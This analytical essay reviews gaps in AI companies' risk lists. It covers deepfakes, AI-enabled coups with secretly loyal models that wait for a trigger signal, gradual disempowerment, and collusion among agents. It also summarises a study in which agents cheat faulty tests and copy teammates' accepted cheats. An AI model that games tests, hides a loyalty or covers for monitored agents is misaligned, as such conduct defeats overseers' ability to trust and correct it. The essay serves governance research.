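There is a good case for leaving this harm to content rules. Thresholds suit abilities that models don't have yet, but image models have been able to make sexualised images of real people for years. Protecting a model's weights from thieves would achieve little when anyone can download a model that does the same. Filters and refusals can prevent most of the harm. They need constant adjustment as users find new wordings, but that is ordinary work for a content team. Other large chatbots could also edit photos by the end of 2025, and none is known to have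 caused harm on Grok's scale.

The Grok episode is therefore weak evidence against content rules in general, but much stronger evidence that nothing forces a company to apply them. xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025. After the public and regulators complained, xAI added technical restrictions within 16 days of the launch, so it could probably have had some ready beforehand.

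The second rule in the EU ban suggests how to close this gap. A provider has to consider what its system can foreseeably produce and have adequate safeguards before putting it on the market. This is close to what the safety frameworks require for biological weapons, but with no minimum number of victims. Companies could have written the same condition into their own policies without calling sexual deepfakes a catastrophe.

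An entry on xAI's list might not have been enough, however. xAI's August framework required a model's rate of dishonest answers in a test to be below 50%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a week later the company released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. At the time, no law required the company to follow its framework. A California law did from 1 January 2026, three days after the photo feature appeared, but by then xAI had published a framework that contained nothing about sexual images.

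## Harms that no test of a single model shows

Unlike sexual deepfakes, some risks that the companies' lists omit or only partly cover could be severe enough to meet any threshold. A small group could use AI to seize power, people could slowly lose influence over the institutions they depend on, and groups of AI agents could go wrong in ways that single agents rarely do. A company could test its model thoroughly and still miss all of these risks.

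### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who wants to take over a country normally needs a great many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a paper on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, no longer needs their consent. The paper says this could happen even in an established democracy, in one of three ways:

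- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who runs an AI project builds systems that appear to serve their customers but really serve that person. For example, military robots could pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army relies on them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few senior people in a company or government keep the best models to themselves. They use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

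Secret loyalty is especially hard to test for. An insider could train a model to behave normally until it receives a certain signal, and testers who don't know the signal would see nothing unusual. Since companies use their models to help build the next ones, a secretly loyal model might also pass its loyalty on to them.

The other two routes do not require the model to have hidden aims. A model that does exactly what the person in charge wants is safe only if that person's intentions are acceptable.

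One reason for doubt is that armies and civil services still consist mostly of people, and a leader could hardly replace them without anyone noticing. Exclusive access also helps only a group with a large lead. If several companies and countries have models of similar strength, the plotters' opponents are equally well equipped. This route is therefore most plausible if automated AI research lets one project get far ahead. Secret loyalty can work without such a lead if customers depend on a single supplier. A plotter who relied on AI instead of people would also have few people left to keep the AI in check, so a misaligned system might end up in charge.

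Anthropic's policy now includes part of this argument. Its entry for automated research covers progress fast enough to disrupt the global balance of power. For models past that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access won't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". The developer should also show that nobody has trained a model, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals, which could include a secret loyalty. In May 2025, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its main security standard because it thought the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk.

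But the recommendation, like Anthropic's other industry-wide ones, isn't a promise, and a coup in one country might not meet the company's very high bar for a catastrophe.

Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from its published principles for Claude. But the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate, so one of the people the controls are meant to restrain also helps decide whether they are good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of each decision. The Trust can order an external review, which is a real check provided the information it receives is honest.

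### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody plots it, no AI is hostile and AI capabilities don't jump suddenly. The paper uses coffee to illustrate how the economy works now. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee mainly to earn money, and customers can buy it because they earn money too. Nobody has to care about coffee drinkers. The economy serves people because it depends on them as both workers and customers.

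The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour and thinking, which gives them a reason to look after people.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer can use AI instead, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
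4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect important decisions, and may not be able to meet their basic needs.

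In the milder version of this outcome, people grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or payments from the state, but have less and less say in how the economy runs. Economic growth would be high, so people might see no reason for alarm. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. A system that replaces a company's staff to cut costs may be doing what the company wants. They think good intentions won't stop the process, because a company that refuses to replace its staff could lose to competitors. They propose some ways to slow it, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

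*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people still do much of the work, the argument stops at its third step.

But even if progress continues and institutions need people less, much more would have to change before people were unable to regain control. Citizens would still have votes, and shareholders would still own companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning enormous sums from it, although many other oil states are autocracies. This suggests that good institutions can survive income that doesn't depend on most citizens' work. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, ministries and army.

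It is also unclear why humanity as a whole would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. The owners would then hold the power, which is closer to the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. That is possible, but the argument then depends on a failure of control as well as on economic competition.

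### What the international report covers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these harms under "systemic risks", meaning risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, uses the term for large-scale harm from individual models. The report began as a project of the Bletchley summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

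The report covers two systemic risks, to work and to human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the writers narrowed this one to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. Concentration of power has no section of its own, although the writing group included Davidson and Hadshar from the coup paper and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud from *Gradual Disempowerment*. The section on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine oversight, and the report excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, in a footnote.

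Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Studies from the US and Denmark found no effect on overall employment. Other studies found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among early-career workers but held steady or grew among older workers. All of this evidence dates from before December 2025.

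Economists disagree about what comes next, partly because only some of them assume that AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on much the same assumption.

The evidence on autonomy comes from studies of narrow tasks. Three months after they began using AI to help find tumours, some clinicians were about 6% worse at finding them without it. In an experiment, 2,784 people labelling data with AI assistance were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

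Findings like these give some support to the idea that people hand over judgement as well as labour to AI, but they are much too limited to show that whole societies are losing control. Bengio and colleagues describe how weaker skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and how many small losses of autonomy could add up to broader effects. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say researchers have no good way to detect or measure them.

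### When agents work together

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like two oncoming drivers who swerve to the same side of the road. In conflict, agents pursue goals that clash. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them not to, for instance if two companies' pricing agents keep prices high, or if a monitoring agent covers for the agent it is supposed to watch.

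Hammond and colleagues say seven factors make such failures more likely, including network effects and destabilising dynamics, in which agents' reactions to one another grow out of control. An early example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs, none of which had to be faulty, reacted to one another and helped send US share prices sharply down and back up in about half an hour.

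In November 2026, Vaid (2026) tested how bad behaviour spreads among agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent again for each round it took part in. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed or reported the problem, while a cheating one wrote code that produced the wrong answer for the faulty test.

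When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and the rest as rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

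After that, what agents saw others do made a large difference:

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat was in the file | 94% | 4% when the file held only honest work |
| A new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% | 32% after starting with an empty file |
| At least one neighbour in a large network had cheated | 44% | 2% when none had |
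| An honest agent posted a warning after the cheat was accepted | 82% | 20% when the cheat had no label |

Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of them still cheated. Where a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

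Vaid connected 256 agents so that each saw the previous code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, which some said in their written reasoning and which the effect of the labels supports. They may also learn a method from a teammate's cheat, since it was the only example of code that passed. The copying of rejected cheats supports this second explanation.

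Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of misalignment. The usual tests do miss it, but many of these results don't require a group. In several experiments Vaid gave agents a file prepared in advance, and a company could give a similar file to a single model before release. The extra sentence about acceptance also made agents working alone cheat far more often, in 30 of 68 cases. Companies could therefore measure much of this susceptibility with better tests of one model. They would need a real group mainly to learn how often the first cheat occurs and how far it spreads.

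How agents respond to cheating also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted, so developers may be able to train models to resist a bad example. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of Vaid's own agents ran on a small group of OpenAI models, 16,129 of them on a single model, and every task involved programming.

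Cheating on a programming exercise does no harm in itself, but if agents doing AI research cheated, one agent's shortcut could end up in the evidence about whether a new model is safe. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that agents could pass discoveries to one another during a test.

### A threshold for one model

Safety frameworks set thresholds for individual models, as if danger were a fixed property of a model. That works reasonably well for help with making a pathogen. But in Vaid's experiments, a few lines in a shared file made the same model go from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating. A model that could plan a coup is also far more dangerous if only one person can use it than if a parliament, the courts and several rival companies all can. Anthropic's entry for misaligned AI partly accounts for how people use a system, but it covers only one company's systems at a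 time.

Before release, a company can test whether its model can do an accountant's work, but not whether millions of firms will dismiss their accountants, or whether a government that no longer depends on those people's taxes will treat them worse. Those effects take years to appear and depend on laws, prices and what other companies sell. Bengio and colleagues note that even realistic tests of work tasks may not predict a system's effects on jobs and wages.

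One company's safeguards can also do little about a process that competition drives. If a developer refused to let its models replace workers, customers could switch to another developer. Agents from different companies will increasingly interact in markets and shared software, where each developer controls only its own agents.

A framework could still include these risks by adding rules about the company to its thresholds for models. For example, a company could promise never to give one executive sole control of its best model. Such a rule requires no test of what the model can do.

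### Measuring the risks anyway

It may be possible to track these risks even without a good test before release. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to estimate the influence people have lost through gradual disempowerment. They report that labour's share of US national income stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so a long and steep fall would be one sign that the economy was becoming less dependent on people. Other things can also lower labour's share, though, and people could lose influence over politics or culture while their wages held up. Labour's share would still be a better indicator than economic growth, which could be fastest when people were losing the most influence.

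Bengio and colleagues suggest following AI adoption, employment, wages and the skills employers look for. Most studies of jobs rely on estimates of which occupations AI could affect, because data on who uses it are scarce, especially outside the US. For human autonomy, they mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff notice when an AI system gives bad advice. A single organisation such as a hospital could already run such a drill, but nobody knows how to run one for a whole society.

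Harms that arise in groups of agents are the easiest of these to study, because researchers can build a group and watch it. Vaid recommends that tests of frontier models let agents see other agents' graded work. Vaid also suggests labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure an honest agent's warning reaches the team before the code is labelled. Companies could adopt these measures without agreeing on a threshold.

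The most direct way to assess the risk of a coup is to examine organisations rather than models. An auditor could check how many people can change a model's training without approval, whether anyone can secretly use a version without safeguards, and whether someone independent of the leadership reads the logs. Searching a model for a secret loyalty is harder, because an auditor who finds none may simply have missed the signal that triggers it.

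### Whose responsibility it is

Some researchers conclude that managing these risks is mainly a job for society as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Much of the work would therefore have to happen "downstream" of the developers, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. Only governments can tax AI profits, pay people who have lost their jobs or change voting rules. A software company that tried to decide how a country shares its wealth would be exercising the kind of power that worries Davidson and colleagues.

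Even for the risks on its own list, Anthropic similarly says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

But companies can't leave everything to governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, and Bengio and colleagues say much of this information stays private. By the time a problem shows up in unemployment or tax figures, the change may be hard to reverse. A government may also be the danger, since one of the routes to a coup begins with a leader replacing officials and soldiers with obedient AI.

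Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects prohibit and prevent the use of their systems for seizing power, audit them for secret loyalties, and share their best capabilities with several independent groups. They also propose that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that if one supplier's robots were secretly loyal to someone, that person would control only part of an army.

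## What decided which risks were listed

Severity alone can't explain which risks AI companies chose to list. An AI-assisted coup could kill as many people as a large cyberattack, yet no company lists it as a separate category. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all list automated AI research, although OpenAI doesn't explain in its entry how such research would lead to mass deaths.

OpenAI's five tests are the clearest published rule for making such a list. The table applies them to the main risks. OpenAI has made its view public for only some rows. It tracks the first three risks, and it has explained why it doesn't track nuclear weapons or self-replication. It says that persuasion fails, but doesn't say which test it fails. The other entries are judgements that a reader could dispute.

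| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Tracked |
| Cyberattack | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapons | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Research category |
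| Self-replication | Fail (immature threat model) | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Research category |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Research category |
| Persuasion | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fail | Removed in 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Never listed |
| Sexualised images of real people | Pass | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Never listed |
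| AI-assisted coup | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Never listed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Never listed |
| Failures among groups of agents | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Never listed |

The tracked risks meet the tests best, as expected, because OpenAI published the tests and the resulting list together. The missing risks fail on four of the five tests between them, so relaxing any one test would have let in only some of them. The risk of failures among groups of agents doesn't clearly fail any test, so the tests don't explain why it isn't listed.

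Google and Anthropic never adopted these tests, and they made different choices from much the same facts. Google lists nuclear weapons and manipulation. Anthropic lists misaligned AI and has dropped cyberattacks from its main policy. Other pressures must have influenced the lists.

### Measurability

Some companies have said that they list roughly the risks they can measure and leave out the rest. Anthropic's first policy favoured catastrophes that the company expected to be able to design tests for. In March 2025 Anthropic said that highly persuasive AI was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) quotes this as a sign that the policy covers only risks that are already well understood. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray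 and colleagues, 2025), the AI company Cohere rejected nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks on similar grounds. Cohere said that studies of these risks used immature methods and often lacked a clear threat model.

A good test has often not been enough to get a risk listed or keep it from being demoted. Google had tests for persuasion in 2024 but left persuasion off its first list. Anyone can count how often a model agrees to undress people in photos, and OpenAI had classifiers for emotional dependence before it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Anthropic and OpenAI both demoted self-replication, even though a ready-made test for it existed.

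Companies have also listed risks they can't measure well. Google includes nuclear weapons despite the secrecy that led OpenAI to move that category. Anthropic added sabotage in February 2026, although the danger depends on tendencies that are very hard to test. It also kept automated AI research on its list after its tests could no longer rule out danger.

Even the best-measured risks can be measured only partly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. When researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. If lists included only risks that could be fully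 measured, they would therefore exclude cyberattack too. Companies have to use judgment to decide how much uncertainty to accept for each risk.

### Precedent and vividness

Precedent doesn't explain the order in which risks were listed. Self-replication came toward the start and sexual deepfakes toward the end, even though no model had ever copied itself and escaped, and deepfakes were doing harm years before any company had a safety framework.

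The inclusion of harms that have never occurred is partly deliberate, since a policy meant to prevent the first disaster can't wait for an example. OpenAI defines its Critical level as a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent", and notes that harms which have never occurred may still need significant safeguards.

Precedents that didn't involve AI probably helped some risks get listed. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts at biological attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic made the biological threat model easier to believe, and ordinary hacking did the same for cyberattacks. Harms caused by AI have mostly led to rules outside the lists, such as OpenAI's tests for sycophancy and the EU's ban on nudification apps. The main exception is the American accord of September 2026, which added unintended access to other systems after several companies reported it.

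How easily people can picture a risk doesn't seem to explain whether it was listed. A nuclear explosion is at least as easy to picture as a biological attack, but OpenAI and Anthropic both took nuclear weapons off their main lists. All three companies list automated AI research, which is abstract.

The explanation is more convincing if it refers to the risks specialists have in mind rather than those that frighten the public. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks already prominent among academics and AI companies. An organisation also specialised in testing for self-replication. But this version of the explanation is hard to disprove, because any risk that reached a list must have been on some specialist's mind.

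### Severity

The severity test is good at excluding milder harms. Sexualised images clearly fail only this one of OpenAI's tests, and it also excludes most everyday bias. But Bengio and colleagues report that a minority of company frameworks do cover large-scale discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Severity also doesn't explain why a risk that is easily severe enough is missing, such as nuclear weapons from OpenAI's main list.

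Companies rarely justify the number at which they consider a harm severe enough to list. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths, 100,000 or more, and warns that a developer could argue for a higher number to avoid stricter rules. That worry is reasonable, but what counts towards the total can matter as much as the total. California's law has a much lower threshold, but its other conditions kept its list from being longer.

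### A single culprit

Anthropic's first policy counted only devastation that an AI model caused directly. Kasirzadeh objects that catastrophes often have several causes. An attacker could combine models that are each safe alone, or automation in many industries could do damage that no single system would. AI could also contribute to an arms race that ends in a war.

Gradual disempowerment, failures among groups of agents, and most social harms have no single cause. The lists mostly leave them out, as expected if they favour harms caused by one model in one event. California's law likewise requires a single incident. Among risks that could be severe enough to list, the lack of a single cause is probably the best predictor that a company will leave one out.

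Automated AI research is an exception, because most of the harm would come from whatever faster progress made possible. A nuclear attack and the flood of images from Grok are exceptions in the other direction, because the attack would have an obvious culprit and the images did have one.

Companies wrote the lists to help decide whether to release a particular model. It is natural to start such a list with harms traceable to that model, and doing so doesn't require bad faith.

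### The cost of listing

Crossing a threshold can prevent a company from releasing a model, so the company has a reason to avoid setting thresholds that it expects its models to cross. Anthropic made a related argument about itself when it changed its policy in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on its escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that a model added little risk even when it added a lot.

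This is credible because the company was describing its own incentives. But the argument is about what happens after a company lists a risk, so it doesn't show that cost kept any risk off a list. Strict consequences make a threshold worth having, though they may also make a company less honest about whether a model has reached it.

Collman and colleagues think that an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and alarm policymakers, and that the gaps in the frameworks are no coincidence. Their case about motives is reasonable, but they have no direct evidence of how any company made a particular choice.

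Business interests could explain some of these choices better than others. They could explain why emotional dependence has no threshold, since users reward the behaviour that causes it. They can't easily explain why every leading company lists automated AI research, which is central to their plans, or why OpenAI and Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from their lists, when keeping them would have done little harm to business. The best evidence against a simple version of this explanation is that OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity. However, OpenAI also found Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the declaration hurt its business much less than the written rule suggests.

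### The law

The influence of law is the easiest to show, because OpenAI put manipulation back on a list only in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements.

Companies in China have responded to law in a similar way. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared government rules with what AI companies prohibit their users from doing. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI, and were the only ones in the study that covered "disrupting social order". Government documents without direct legal force seem to influence companies much less. None of the policies in the study covered uses of AI that undermine workers, which President Biden's 2023 order warned against.

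The first company lists came before the laws and partly inspired them, so the laws can't have determined which risks those lists included. Legal requirements also seem more effective at getting a risk listed than at attaching consequences to it, since OpenAI's new manipulation entry has no thresholds.

### Four kinds of omission

A risk may have no effective entry for different reasons, and they call for different remedies:

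- **Nobody considered it.** This is hard to establish, because a company may have discussed a risk without publishing anything. Failures among groups of agents are a plausible example from the first frameworks. The remedy is a wider search.
- **The company considered it and left it out.** Anthropic did this with persuasion, and Cohere did it with self-replication. Companies also knew about sexual deepfakes and left them to content rules. Outsiders need to see the reasons.
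- **The company listed it and later removed it.** OpenAI did this with persuasion, and Anthropic did it with nuclear weapons. A record of each change, with the evidence behind it, would help others judge whether the risk had really become less important.
- **The company listed it, but its rules didn't apply where the harm arose.** The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, while OpenAI's safeguards against misuse began at release. Another entry on the list would have made no difference.

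Few of the harms that have occurred happened because no one had imagined them. Researchers had written about misplaced trust in chatbots before the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI had warned that a model might get around its sandboxes. In these cases, the companies failed to turn known risks into a rule that could stop or change something.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company rejected a risk or never thought of it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how well they explain why they exclude risks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10%. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including risks but generally don't say which criteria an excluded risk fails to meet.

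### How much the lists cover

Three studies have measured coverage, each using different kinds of documents.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected existing taxonomies of AI risk. The first search produced 17,288 records. The researchers screened these with the help of machine learning and asked experts for more, which gave them 74 documents by the 2026 version. They extracted 1,725 risks and sorted them into 24 groups. The average document covered only 8 of the groups, with a range of 1 to 20. Just 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. About 62% of the classified risks arise after a company deploys a model and 13% before, although the Hugging Face break-in came from a test.

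Most of these documents are academic, so academics as well as companies cover only part of the subject. The study doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and a risk that few authors mention may be unimportant. The researchers also didn't have two people classify every risk independently, which would have reduced errors.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers eight government policies and 16 company policies from nine developers, and divides their contents into 314 detailed categories. It excludes safety frameworks by design, so it is useful for checking the usual defence of the short lists, that other policies cover the other risks.

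The study combined the company policies into 13 sets. All 13 covered harassment and privacy violations, but only one, from the image-model company Stability AI, specifically covered nudity without consent. The study came about eighteen months before the Grok episode and didn't include xAI. The other companies' general bans on harassment or sexual content may have covered such images, and companies that made only language models had less reason to mention them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that usage policies name every specific harm that the lists of dangerous capabilities leave out.

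The same study also found that EU rules mentioned 23 broad risk categories, including those in the non-binding recitals, but that the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four areas of risk. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 10% on commitments to look for unfamiliar kinds of risk. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to immature science.

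These scores depend heavily on the scorers. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which took the criteria from its own earlier proposal and helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They scored written commitments, so a company that searches widely without promising to would score badly. They used the version of Anthropic's policy that predates its 2026 changes. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this one put Meta slightly ahead. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. The near-zero scores on searching for new risks are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a framework commits to that search.

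### The case for short lists

Each entry on a list needs a threat model, tests, specialists and safeguards. A company that tried to provide these for 314 categories would handle most of them badly, and its staff might miss a serious warning among hundreds of minor ones. DeepMind's broad 2021 taxonomy was useful to researchers, but it set no threshold for withholding a model.

Adding a vague category may protect nobody. OpenAI's document for regulators names nuclear and radiological weapons but sets no tiers for them, so no test result would trigger anything, yet readers may think the company has the risk under control. An added category can also be harmful in itself. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* notes that some of the extra categories in Chinese policies, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship.

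These are good reasons to have few thresholds, but they don't justify any particular selection of risks. They also depend on other policies working, and xAI's content rules didn't work.

The length of a list may also depend on practical matters that have little to do with the risks. The early international classification of diseases had about 200 entries because that was as many as would fit on a census sheet, according to *Sorting Things Out*, a 1999 book by the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. OpenAI similarly said in 2023 that it had grouped some risks together for efficiency.

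Disease classifications also include categories such as "other", where a doctor can record a death that fits nowhere else. If many deaths are recorded there, someone may notice that a category is missing. The companies' safety frameworks have no such category, so a harm they don't list can happen repeatedly without affecting their results.

### What the cases can't settle

People know about these cases because something went wrong or because a company changed its list. Nobody notices when a company ignores a risk that never causes harm, so the known cases probably make the omissions look worse than they were. A fairer test would track what happened to every risk in an early taxonomy, such as the 21 in DeepMind's.

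The companies' discussions are also private, so outsiders can read the stated reasons but not the drafts, objections or rejected alternatives. The companies did not decide independently, either. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta and says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. If several companies list biology, they may therefore have made fewer separate judgements than it seems.

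Almost every explanation predicts that biology would be listed, so its inclusion doesn't help to choose between them. Only the few cases where the explanations disagree can do that. Nuclear weapons are severe and vivid but hard to study. Sexualised images are easy to measure and have plenty of precedent, but they fall below the severity thresholds. With so few cases, the minutes of a single internal meeting could change which explanation seems most likely.

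### Finding omissions sooner

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies start with the risks in the published literature and exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. It also recommends that they document the reason for each exclusion. The standard is demanding because scientists have no such agreement about gradual disempowerment, for example, so every company would have to assess that risk without a good test. Documenting reasons is much easier and would be useful even without the rest of the standard.

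They also recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company look for dangers without a fixed set of categories. Anything that looks serious then gets closer study in several stages. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. Testers who checked only what such a model had learned in training might miss that a user could supply dangerous biological information during the conversation.

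Barnett and Thiergart warn that testers can still look only for dangers they can imagine. A language model also trained on genetic data might find a biological threat that no human expert would think of. A more ordinary problem is that a company can release a model despite its expert testers' unease, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. An open-ended search helps only if the company is willing to delay a release over an imprecise warning.

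Incident reporting can find risks that such a search misses. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry investigates accidents and near misses partly to turn unexpected risks into documented ones. Each documented risk then needs either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit acceptance. OpenAI's incident plan draws on automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and covers more than the incidents the company must report by law.

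Near misses are especially valuable because they give a warning before the damage. An OpenAI team saw such a warning weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and a good reporting system might have made the company's leaders understand why it mattered. But incident reports can't prevent a catastrophe that comes without a near miss, and they work better for sudden failures than for a slow loss of influence over institutions.

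OpenAI can list a risk as a research category while the threat model or tests for it are still weak. Under the framework, the likely next step for self-replication is to become a tracked category, but the framework sets no deadline, and OpenAI was still using the 2025 list in September 2026. A company also has to choose which risks become research categories, and OpenAI didn't choose persuasion.

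Outside reviewers could question the list itself, but the reviews companies have promised are narrower. Williams and Freund describe two at Anthropic: a yearly check on whether the company has followed its main procedures, and a review of heavily redacted Risk Reports on highly capable models. Anthropic says broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

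Collman and colleagues also want companies to estimate the total chance of catastrophe, including from dangers that nobody has identified. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They accept that the estimate for unknown dangers would be little more than a guess, but a company making one would have to state how much risk it thinks its list leaves out. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to guess low, so outside reviewers should make their own estimate.
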